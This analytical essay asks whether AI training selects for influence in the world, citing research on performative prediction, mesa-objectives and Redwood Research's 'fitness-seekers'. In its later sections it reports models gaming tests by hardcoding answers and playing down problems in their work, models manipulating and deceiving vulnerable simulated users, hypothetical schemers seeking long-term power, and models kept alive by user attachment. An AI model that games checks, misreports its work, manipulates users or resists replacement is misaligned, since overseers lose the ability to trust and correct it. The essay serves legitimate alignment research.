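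In a reply to Soares, Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favor brains that valued it. He compares instilling that value through selection to directing a plane to a particular airport when you can change only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. An AI system, by contrast, will probably have some concept of human values during training.

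James Payor was not convinced. Training does adjust a network directly, but it favors whatever small changes improve the results, without identifying which parts of the network hold its values, so it could produce a similar muddle.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that evolution shows this can happen, but argues that any stronger claim should come from experiments on AI systems, which researchers can now run. Steven Byrnes had already taken much the same position in a comment on Cannell's essay. He won't estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without details of the training algorithm, and he doesn't think evolution resembles future AI training closely enough to base an estimate on it.

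### Four verdicts

The human case looks different under each measure:

| Measure | How humans score | Is this a case of misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Far above other great apes, far below many bacteria | No, if success means large numbers |
| Relative gene frequency | No score for the species as a whole, because human genes always make up 100% of the human gene pool | No verdict on the species; some people's genes gain at the expense of others' |
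| Fitness achieved against fitness available | Low for the many people who could have more children and choose not to | Yes, in the sense of selection-misalignment |
| Influence on large features | Extremely high | No verdict |

The entry for relative frequency shows why Cannell and his critics often failed to address each other's arguments. His critics were right that selection favors relative frequency, but humanity can neither succeed nor fail by that measure. Their evidence of failure came instead from the chances people pass up.

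### What humans did to other mammals

To score humans on influence, we need a large feature of the world, such as the total weight of each kind of mammal. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues estimate that people weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and domesticated mammals about 630 million. They put wild land mammals at only about 20 million tonnes and wild sea mammals at about 40 million, so wild mammals made up roughly 6% of the total.

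*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The combined weight of people and domesticated mammals has since risen to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

These figures do not yet measure influence, because the world of 1850 already contained humans, who had hunted many large animals to extinction. The pattern must also be small, which rules out eight billion people. It is better to take the small population of early humans in Africa as the pattern and a world in which they died out as the baseline. If no similar species had taken their place, there would be no farm animals today, and wild mammals would almost certainly weigh far more in total. If Neanderthals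 had developed farming instead, the difference would be smaller. Nobody can calculate the exact size of the effect, but it is large enough to make humans an extreme case under any baseline without another farming species.

Domesticated mammals outweigh people, so this influence goes well beyond human reproduction. Much of it consists of changes to the numbers of other species.

### Crediting people and chickens

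Chickens outnumber people, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, and farmers use a great deal of land to grow chicken feed. It is unclear whether to credit this effect on the land to the chickens or to the people who breed them.

Suppose a region has 100 square kilometers of cropland, of which 40 grow chicken feed. Without chickens, people would use 25 of those 40 to grow other food for themselves, so cropland would shrink by 15 square kilometers. Without people, there would be no cropland, a reduction of 100. The chickens' influence is therefore 15, although their feed occupies 40, and the people's influence is 100.

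The two influences add up to 115, more than all the cropland in the region. A method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gives shares that add up to 100, by averaging what each party adds over every possible order of arrival. Chickens add nothing if they arrive first and 15 if they arrive second, so their share is 7.5. People add 85 if they arrive first and 100 if they arrive second, so their share is 92.5.

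But these shares depend on who is on the list. The region would also have no cropland without the plants that people grow, or without the cyanobacteria that first put oxygen in the air. Adding them to the list would reduce everyone else's share, even though nothing about people or chickens had changed. It is better not to add influences up, because they overlap, and an early cause and a later one in the same chain can both have full influence on the result.

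The influences of people and chickens overlap, but a difference appears if we imagine changing what each prefers to eat instead of removing either one. If people decided to eat beans instead of chicken, most of the chickens would disappear within a few years and the land would grow other crops. If chickens came to prefer a different grain, farmers would decide whether to plant it. People therefore control the effect that chickens have on the land, and they also control how many chickens there are. Farmers slaughter most meat chickens before they are old enough to breed, so the typical bird leaves no offspring even though its species is one of the most numerous on Earth.

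### Influence without a motive

The scale of human influence doesn't show whether humans are misaligned. Pace guesses that if early humans had evolved with the same intelligence but had cared only about spreading their genes, the human population would be 10 to 1,000 times its present size. Such people would probably have cleared even more land and left even fewer wild animals. Their influence would be at least as extreme as ours, yet they would be pursuing exactly what selection had favored.

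To call humans misaligned, we therefore have to say what they are misaligned with and find out what they are trying to do. We can learn about their aims from choices in which fitness conflicts with other goals, such as whether to donate sperm. The total weight of the world's cattle can't replace that evidence.

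## Whether training scores determine influence in the world

Developers choose AI systems largely by their training scores, much as natural selection favors organisms that reproduce more. Selection for reproduction produced humans, who also affect the world enormously in other ways. How closely are an AI system's training scores related to its effects on the world?

### Two universes and two postulates

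The essay treats a network in training as part of two universes, each with its own configurations and update rule. One is the physical universe, or the ordinary world, and the other is the training universe. A configuration of the training universe is a set of values for the network's parameters, or weights. Its update rule is the training algorithm, which changes the weights at each step according to the loss, a measure of how badly the network did on the latest data.

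The author doubted that it makes sense to talk about influence in the training universe. It might make sense if some small feature of the starting weights determined whether training ends in anything useful. One could then change that feature, rerun training and compare the final losses. But this would measure the feature's influence over the network, while the essay is about the network's influence over everything else.

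Two postulates connect the universes:

1. Some training universe would, if it ran for long enough, produce something highly influential in the physical universe.
2. The training that people actually do has a reasonable chance of creating such a training universe.

The author illustrated the first postulate with a very capable system that learns by trial and error and whose reward depends on a large feature of the physical world. The author argued that if the system were optimal, its training would have the highest possible compatibility with the real world. This is nearly right, because an optimal agent rewarded for grass cover will increase the expected grass cover as far as its actions allow. But if the grass would have flourished anyway, the agent can get a perfect score without making any difference. An agent that burned the grass would have more influence despite a lower score.

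The second postulate is bolder because it concerns real training. The essay's argument is that people want AI systems to do useful things in the world, so they choose training tasks with that in mind. People want the same from all technology, but AI combines a lot of search with a lot of information about the world. Designing a shovel takes much less search than training a network, and a program that finds the shortest route on a map learns much less about the world. This is a good reason to expect some compatibility, but it doesn't show how much.

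### What screens off what

One reader of the essay expected the training environment to screen off the deployment environment, where people use the finished system. A screens off B from C if, once we know A, B gives us no further information about C. For example, if a teacher grades an exam only on the written answers, the answers screen off the student's hours of study from the grade. The reader argued that a future AI system would be influential because training had rewarded intelligence, and that its influence after deployment could not shape it by some other route.

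The author replied that once we know how much influence a system has in the real world, we learn nothing more about its impact from its training score.

These claims sound opposed, but they concern different links in a chain:

training environment → trained system → score → deployment → feature

The trained system also affects deployment and the feature directly, because people respond to what it does as well as to its score.

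The reader's claim is about how the trained system comes to be as it is, while the author's is about the feature at the other end of the chain. Adding a system's influence to the baseline gives the feature's expected value with the system, and knowing the score can't improve on that figure. The author's claim is therefore true by definition, as the author pointed out, and would be true even if scores and influence were unrelated.

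Training could fully screen off influence even if its outcome were random, although the author also argued that the outcome would have to be essentially deterministic. Suppose the maze training described earlier produces a door-seeker in half of all runs and a red-seeker in the other half. If the developer learns that customers have mazes with blue doors, the odds are still even. The training environment screens off the deployment environment from the kind of agent that emerges, even though chance decides which kind it is.

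Someone who wants to predict a system's influence needs to know whether anything else about the system matters once its training score is known. In the maze example, other things do matter, because both agents earn the same reward in training and the score can't distinguish them. The author similarly warned that a system might behave badly even if a perfect optimizer of the training objective would behave well, but found it plausible that near-optimal systems would behave well if optimal ones did. The maze is a counterexample to relying on this, because both agents are exactly optimal in training.

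### Compatibility as a correlation

The essay does not define compatibility. One could define it as the correlation, r, between score and influence across all the systems that a training process could produce. If score and influence follow a joint normal distribution, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average, a system with score s has an expected influence of r × s. Its actual influence varies around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

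Suppose a developer trains 1,000 systems and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that system's score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation r between score and influence is 0.5, its expected influence is 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around that estimate. It is about 97% likely to be more influential than the average system. But the most influential of the 1,000 would, on average, be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in influence, so choosing by score gives half the expected gain in influence that choosing by influence would.

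Searching through more systems helps little. The best of a million systems scores about 4.86 on average, which raises its expected influence to 2.43. The developer could get the same result from 1,000 systems by making the training tasks more relevant to the world, raising r from 0.5 to 0.75.

One weakness of this definition is that the value of r depends on which systems one includes. Most settings of a network's weights produce gibberish, so even a crude test will separate them from the few that could influence anyone, but the same test might be almost useless for comparing the best models. Another weakness is that joint normality may fail for extreme scores, which are the ones developers select. One could instead define compatibility as the expected influence of the system that training selects, minus that of a system picked at random.

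A correlation also doesn't show that raising a system's score would raise its influence. A rich company can afford both the computing power for high scores and the advertising that attracts customers. But a score can itself cause influence if customers choose models by their published results. A company that published a falsely high score would then gain users without improving its model.

Finally, r does not distinguish between kinds of influence. Two training methods could have the same r even if one produces systems that speed up vaccine research and the other produces systems that cause blackouts. The essay also notes that training could be highly compatible with the world without anyone knowing what sort of influence it favored.

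### Effects on the world that raise a score

A system's influence can also affect its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, perhaps by driving away readers with unusual tastes. The paper calls such an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and examines when a hidden incentive would start to affect behavior.

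In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set up the agents to learn only from the immediate reward, so an agent that worked as intended would defect. With ordinary training, nearly all the agents defected.

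The researchers then added population-based training, which works somewhat like natural selection: it trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and replacements were frequent, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards had not changed. An agent that has just cooperated is one point better off at the next step, so selection can favor agents that tend to cooperate. Another algorithm, without a selection step, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions that the researchers had specially arranged.

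Their remedy was to keep moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation, though cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents. Cooperating affected the environment as much as before, but it no longer made an agent more likely to be copied. In biological terms, the agents' influence no longer contributed to their relative fitness.

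Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, using 20 systems in each of 20 trials. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the systems more accurate, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change only if they were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive. Moving the systems between copies of the environment did not solve the problem in this experiment. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can show that selection amplifies such changes, but not how large they are in reality.

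Later work found a similar problem in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. The incentive was explicit because the users' approval was the score. But a developer who tested such a model on a few typical users could easily miss the influence that had raised its score.

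### Retraining on a changed world

Developers often respond to changes in the world by training a new model on recent data, which may include the effects of the old model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose a website predicts that a reader will click on a political article with probability θ. The site displays the article more prominently when θ is higher, and the actual probability of a click is 0.4 + 0.4θ. Before the site uses predictions, 40% of readers click. The first model learns to predict 0.4, which raises the click rate to 0.56. A second model learns to predict 0.56, which raises the rate to about 0.62. With further rounds, the prediction and the click rate both approach 2/3. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the model is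 the best possible fit to the data that results from using it.

At this point, the average squared error is 0.222. A model that always predicted 1 would have a lower error of 0.2, because its prediction would raise the click rate to 0.8 and so be wrong about only 20% of readers. That prediction is too high, but it makes readers more alike and therefore easier to predict.

The general difference lies in which data each method considers. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using model θ, and ℓ is the loss, then

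- retraining chooses the θ′ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ′), where Z comes from D(θ) and θ is the current model;
- the performative optimum is the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ).

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the loss at the optimum is never higher than at a stable point. In the example, compared with a site that makes no predictions, repeated retraining increases the click rate by 27 percentage points and the optimum increases it by 40. Both methods use the same measure of error, so the measure alone doesn't determine a system's influence. It also matters whether the training method can take advantage of the system's effects on its own data.

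Retraining converges in this example because any change in the prediction changes the click rate by only 40% as much. Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions under which retraining converges. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a similar result for models that learn from text or images generated by earlier models. Training converges if the generated share of the data is small enough.

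Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is very strong. The proof requires a suitable restraint on the model's parameters and a stable signal in the data, roughly a pattern that persists whatever the model does. Hardt uses the same idea to explain why language models can remain stable when they train on text from other models. A model can be stable in this sense and still have a large influence. In the website example, the predictions stop changing only after the click rate has risen by two-thirds.

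### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI emphasized at launch that GPT-5 did better on software engineering tests and invented facts less often. Many users wanted GPT-4o back because GPT-5 lacked the personality they had grown attached to. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

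Users also protested for reasons other than attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines 1,482 posts, quotes one user who called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business" and others who resented losing the choice between models. A petition to keep GPT-4o gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

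OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, since only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. The company said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback had "directly shaped" two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

This case complicates the reader's claim that training screens off deployment. GPT-4o's effects on its users helped determine what OpenAI wanted from later models, though they could not change how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o itself. By the end, hardly anyone was using GPT-4o, but its influence continued through models that OpenAI had altered in response to the protest. The size of this influence is uncertain, because OpenAI might have made its models warmer without a protest, and the only account of its reasons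 comes from the company.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its removal. If developers tend to keep models whose removal people would protest, they are selecting for attachment, even if no training score measures it. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, which shows that this pressure has limits, but the campaign to save it continued. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were asking OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the model's weights. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, but planned to withdraw the oldest version on October 23.

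### Measuring influence on scientific writing

AI's influence on some large features can be estimated against an explicit baseline. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts a method from research on the Covid pandemic. Researchers estimate excess deaths by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected without the pandemic. The paper makes the same kind of comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

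For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, before language models could have had much effect. If the share had risen, they assumed it would keep rising at the same rate until 2024. Otherwise, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as this baseline predicted. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points above the baseline.

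They then combined words to estimate the minimum share of abstracts that people had written or edited with language models. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% for 2024, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. By comparison, the excess for four words about Covid was 6.9% in 2021. Nearly all the excess words during the pandemic concerned the subject of the research, while nearly all those in 2024 were stylistic.

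*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), an update by some of the same researchers, gives much higher figures. They analyzed about 1.2 million full papers and based expected word frequencies on the years 2018 to 2022. They point out that the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency underestimates the use of language models. In December 2025, for instance, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points, but a language model could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. At least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts therefore involved a language model.

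In general, if q is the observed frequency and p the expected one, the minimum is (q − p)/(1 − p). This comes close to the true share if nearly every text that involved a language model contains at least one word from the set. By choosing large sets of words with this in mind, Holzwarth and colleagues obtained these estimates:

| Period | Abstracts | Full papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
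| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

The figures for full papers are higher partly because a paper counts if any section shows signs of a language model. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for descriptions of methods. In tests on simulated texts, the procedure recovered the true share to within two percentage points.

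The simulation could not test the baseline, because nobody knows how scientists would have written in 2025 without language models, and extending a trend becomes less reliable with each year. People may also adopt words from language models in their own writing, or avoid words that now look artificial. Both groups of researchers expect these changes to be smaller and slower than the effects of direct use.

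The simple gap in word frequency is a better measure of language models' influence on language than the corrected figure, because it includes borrowed words, which would not have spread without the models. The corrected figure is better for estimating how many scientists use the models, since borrowed words are a source of error in that estimate. If the baseline is right, the gap for "these" means that language models raised the share of abstracts containing the word by 17 percentage points.

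These studies measure the influence of language models as a whole, compared with a world without any of them. To estimate the correlation between score and influence, researchers would need separate figures for many models. Kobak and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish one language model's influence from another's.

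## What the answer means for identifying the mesa-objective

A network's mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between its own options, and the essay asked whether influence could be the mesa-objective worth studying. Taken literally, this would mean that AI systems try to be influential. But the essay defined influence by a system's effects, so the suggestion could also mean something weaker. Three claims are easy to confuse:

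- **Selection for influence:** people and markets tend to keep the AI systems that have more influence.
- **Influential results:** the systems that survive this process change the world a great deal.
- **Aiming at influence:** the surviving systems try to gain or keep influence.

None of these claims implies the next, though each seems to. Suppose a company has ten spelling checkers and keeps the one its customers would miss most. The company is selecting for influence, but it can choose only from what is available, so the winner is still a spelling checker and has little effect on the world.

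A system's influence doesn't show what it aims at. Cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere without aiming at anything, and a system that does aim at influence may have none if someone soon switches it off.

Some writers infer aims directly from selection. Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Dog breeders who keep the most docile puppies in each litter are selecting very strongly, yet they end up with animals that have little drive to dominate. A company that withdrew every model that grabbed resources would also be selecting for docility, as long as it could tell which models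 did so.

### Objectives that an observer can see

Even a perfect measurement of influence could not identify a mesa-objective by itself. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and two systems that behave identically can run different algorithms. They use a separate term, the behavioral objective, for what a system's behavior appears to optimize, or more precisely, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a system's choices a reward function under which those choices are good.

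Arguably, everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick, because one can always write down a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the thing does and 0 for anything else. Knowing such an objective doesn't help anyone predict what the thing will do. Hubinger and colleagues expect the behavioral objective of a mesa-optimizer to be more informative, because the system computes its actions from its mesa-objective. They assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it isn't necessary, a system could consistently pursue a dangerous aim without having a mesa-objective by their definition.

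Influence is a poorer guide to the mesa-objective than the behavioral objective is, because it includes side effects. A network that plans routes for delivery trucks also changes fuel sales, road wear and the noise outside people's houses. A complete list of these effects would not reveal that the network compares routes only by travel time. Taufeeque and colleagues had to look inside the Sokoban network described earlier to find out that it ignored path length when it ranked paths.

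### The missing link between base objective and mesa-objective

Perhaps a developer could instead infer the mesa-objective from what the base objective rewards. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the gap between these two objectives the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski describes the inner problem as the "conspicuous absence of a formal connection" between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A rich space of possible networks contains some mesa-optimizers with harmful objectives, even if they are a tiny fraction of it. Powerful training narrows the space to the tiny fraction of networks that score very well. Some of the harmful ones will be among them, and training may pick one. A developer who wants a guarantee needs an argument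 that this is extremely unlikely.

Someone told Demski about a plan to shape a mesa-objective only roughly, for instance by giving a network an early preference for cooperation or a dislike of risk. Demski replied that without a formal connection, nothing guarantees even a rough correspondence. He complains that many people respond to the problem by attacking the evolution analogy or other illustrations of how it might arise, but refuting an illustration doesn't supply the missing guarantee.

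Demski objects that an obvious remedy, favoring simple networks, may fail because the world contains people. A mesa-optimizer should take more bits to describe than a network that only models the world, because it must also store a goal and a method of planning. But a network that learns to predict human writing must already represent goals and planning, because people have goals and make plans, and it could reuse this machinery. Suppose the network needs 10,000 bits to represent how people plan, and 50 more to apply the same method to a goal of its own. The mesa-optimizer then needs only 50 extra bits, which is too few for a preference for simplicity to rule it out reliably.

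Penalizing computation instead, to get a network that just looks up memorized answers, could still favor planning. A table that covers every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Many algorithms, possibly including planning, need far less computation, so the penalty would favor them over the table.

Demski also finds "internal search" too vague for a proof and lists possible replacements. One is how much reasoning a system does while in use, and another is whether it explicitly represents a goal. A third ignores the system's workings and measures how often it makes mistakes in new situations, perhaps weighting each mistake by its importance. The weighting matters because a system that is right 999,999 times in a million could do all its damage in the remaining case.

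This last definition is closer to influence than to search, since it concerns the consequences of a system's actions. A strong enough guarantee about those consequences would make the system safe even if nobody knew its mesa-objective. But nobody has such a guarantee for situations that training did not cover.

### Patterns that compete to control behavior

If training selects between whole networks, it may also select between tendencies within one network. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano compared training to market competition and to ecology. He suggested that all three can produce patterns he called "greedy", because they act to gain more influence for themselves. If these patterns took over most of a system's behavior, the system could fail abruptly. The idea concerned patterns that increase their own power, though one press account took it to be about social influence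 over people.

Christiano's patterns both benefit from selection and aim at influence. A more recent account treats these as separate properties. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen of that AI safety organization, considers cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI system's thinking that can drive its actions. A pattern's actions during training have consequences, and one of these may be that training strengthens the pattern itself. Mallen treats a pattern as fit if it goes on to influence the system's behavior in deployment. Put simply, the chain of causes is

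action → reward → reinforcement → influence on behavior in deployment → long-term power

Which patterns would act in training so as to get themselves selected? Mallen's answer includes several quite different motivations:

- A **reward-seeker** wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- An **influence-seeker** wants to be what drives the system's behavior in deployment. It wants this for its own sake and will give up reward to get it.
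- A **schemer** has some other long-term goal and seeks influence in deployment because it would help.
- A **kludge** is a collection of narrower drives and habits that together earn high scores. It might flatter users and write code that passes only the known tests.

Mallen calls reward-seekers and influence-seekers "fitness-seekers", since their aims are either influence in deployment or something just before it in the chain. The family has other members. One wants only the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

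Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language model training usually gives a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action in the task then has the same return, so this pattern behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. The two can behave differently if training scores separate actions by separate standards.

### Why they act alike in training and differ later

On an ordinary training task, the action that earns the most reward also does the most to keep a pattern in the system, and a pattern that stays in the system may later gain power. If there is one best way to act, all four motivations lead to it. To tell them apart, one has to find situations where these benefits conflict. The table gives the expected choice of an idealized version of each:

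| Motivation | Ordinary training task | Choice between high reward now and staying in use | Choice between staying in use and long-term power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Earns the highest score | Takes the reward | Takes whichever brings more reward now |
| Influence-seeker | Earns the highest score | Stays in use | Stays in use |
| Schemer | Earns the highest score | Stays in use, if that helps its long-term goal | Takes the power |
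| Kludge | Earns the highest score | Follows whatever habit the situation triggers | Follows whatever habit the situation triggers |

Influence-seekers and schemers differ mainly in their time horizons. An influence-seeker cares about the present round of selection or the present deployment, while a schemer may care about what happens decades later. Mallen expects real systems to mix these motivations, with blurry boundaries between them.

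Reward and reinforcement can diverge even during training. Many training methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Past that limit, a higher return doesn't strengthen the pattern that earned it any further. Suppose the limit is reached at a return of 5, and a pattern can choose between a certain return of 5 and a 10% chance of 100. The gamble has the higher average return, 10 against 5, but it strengthens the pattern by only 0.5 on average, because a return of 100 counts as 5. A pattern that maximized expected return would gamble, and would be reinforced less than an influence-seeker that took the certain 5. Mallen points out that training might equally produce a pattern that still pursues return but is indifferent to very large amounts of it.

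If all four motivations do equally well in training, something else must determine which one emerges. Training may favor fitness-seekers and schemers because each has a single goal that applies everywhere, so many different tasks can strengthen the same pattern. A schemer also has to reason that it should seek fitness only while doing so serves its long-term goal. Training never uses that condition, so it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Mallen acknowledges that an influence-seeker's readiness to seek influence by means other than scoring well could disappear in the same way.

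One reader doubted that a single goal would be simpler. A general goal saves space only if it replaces many separate rules. If wanting reward only teaches a system to do well on tests, it might be just as easy for the system to learn that directly. Whether a single goal is simpler therefore depends largely on how many useful decisions follow from it that the system would not otherwise have learned. Mallen doesn't claim to know how many there are, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

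Another reader asked whether fitness-seeking is just another name for goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Mallen replied that it is a particular class of goal misgeneralization, in which the system may do better in training than one with the motivation its developers intended, because it also exploits any mistakes in the scoring. The red-seeking maze agent, by contrast, only equals the door-seeker in training. When a fitness-seeker does better, the base objective favors the wrong mesa-objective, and more training on the same objective would make matters worse.

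### Where fitness and influence coincide

In Mallen's account, a pattern's fitness is its influence on the system's behavior in deployment. Suppose two patterns each start with control of half of a model's decisions, and each update multiplies the ratio of the first pattern's share to the second's by 1.1. After 50 updates, the ratio is 117 to 1 and the first pattern controls 99% of decisions. If the first pattern were absent, its share would be zero, so its influence on its own share is 99 percentage points.

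The two quantities coincide here because the chosen feature is the pattern's own persistence. The same reduction holds for the size of a lineage, under similar assumptions, but it does not extend to influence over the rest of the world.

The losing pattern might have given users the same answers, since a reward-seeker and a kludge could be indistinguishable as long as the model's work resembles its training. Replacing one with the other would then change nothing outside the model, so the favored pattern could control nearly all of the model's decisions without influencing anything else. Conversely, a pattern that controls one decision in a million could have enormous influence if that decision is whether to shut down a power grid.

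How much a pattern changes the world also depends on the task. A reward-seeker that gets its reward after one small piece of work has little time or reason to attempt anything large-scale. If a reward-seeker with the same motivation treats a whole deployment as a single episode, gaining control over its surroundings could become the surest way to a high reward.

So an influence-seeker need not seek influence in the essay's sense. Mallen suggests that one might be satisfied with helping to review code alongside other AI systems, as long as it stays in use. A schemer does try to change large features of the world, but only as a means to its goal. None of the four motivations is a desire to make a difference to the world for its own sake, and evidence that a system has made a large difference would not show which of the four it has.

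### Goals that change after training

Selection during training explains at most the motivations a system starts with. Mallen thinks the account's most important omission is reflection (what happens when a system thinks about its own goals), and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

Fitness-seeking goals seem especially likely to change in this way, because they make clear sense only in situations that resemble training. A reward-seeker that learns nobody is assigning rewards any more might act as though it were still in training, fall back on its other drives, or start to think about what it really wants, with unpredictable results. Long-term goals have an advantage here, because a pattern with a plan for the next century has much more reason to preserve itself than one that cares only about its current reward. Even an influence-seeker could change without much reflection.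 Once its place in a deployment is secure, its near-term wishes are mostly satisfied, so any slight concern for its influence in later years becomes relatively more important.

One reader questioned whether training and deployment can be separated at all. Developers may rate and learn from a model's work long after release, so release does not end selection. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether anyone can still modify the model. This seems right, and it changes how to read the table. A model's behavior after release is not a clean test of its mesa-objective if the model has reason to expect further training.

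Goals can also spread from one copy of a system to another. Mallen observes that culture explains much of human motivation that selection in the ancestral environment does not, and expects the same of AI systems once they are stable enough. For now, they tend to become incoherent over very long stretches of work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how this spread might begin. One copy adopts an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and passes it on through memory files, shared code or further training. The goal may need to arise only once. As a precedent, Mallen cites a period when the chatbot Grok often referred to itself on X as "Mecha-Hitler". That is an example of an odd trait spreading, but not of anything working to spread a goal.

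This possibility is the best argument for a link between being selected for influence and aiming at it. If goals spread because the systems that hold them work to spread them, a goal that gives its holders a reason to recruit others should outcompete one that doesn't. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives such a reason, since more workers make success more likely. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in AI systems, and Redwood Research presents its analysis as speculation about the future.

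### What current models' behavior shows

According to Redwood Research, AI systems now routinely try to score well in ways their developers didn't intend, such as writing the answers to known test cases into their code, training on test data and playing down problems in their work. Mallen calls this misbehavior "still somewhat incoherent" but thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. This is an informed impression, not an experimental result. Some of the examples come from Ryan Greenblatt's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Mallen thinks much of what Greenblatt saw was probably due to the unusually large and difficult tasks he gave the models. When a model can't complete a task honestly, it has few ways to appear successful other than misbehaving.

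Cheating on a test also fits several of the motivations in the table. A reward-seeker would do it for the score, and a schemer might do it to avoid being trained away. A kludge could do it out of a habit of making error messages disappear. The models that Williams and Carroll rewarded for positive feedback are just as ambiguous. They may have wanted approval, or they may have learned separate tricks for users who seemed easy to manipulate.

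The difference matters for predicting what these systems will do next. A capable system that wants reward would look for new ways to get it as they became available, whereas one with a set of habits tuned to its training is less likely to carry out a strategy unlike anything it has done before.

### Inferring goals from choices

Statistics can help to infer an objective from behavior, as long as the observer sees choices where the possible objectives lead to different actions. Suppose each of the two maze agents goes to the wrong place 10% of the time, and an observer starts with even odds on which one they are watching. The odds stay even after a thousand mazes where the only red thing is the door, because both objectives predict the same behavior. Then the observer puts the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red object, and it goes to the red object. A red-seeker does this with probability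 0.9 and a door-seeker with probability 0.1, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that the agent seeks red things. Two more results like this raise them to 729 to 1.

The observer can also measure how much of the agent's behavior a supposed goal explains. If a maze has four places to go, guessing at random gives each a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent goes to the red one 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Predicting its choices from the goal of reaching red things then beats random guessing by an average of 1.37 bits per maze, out of a possible 2. If the agent wanders at random, no goal predicts its choices better than guessing does.

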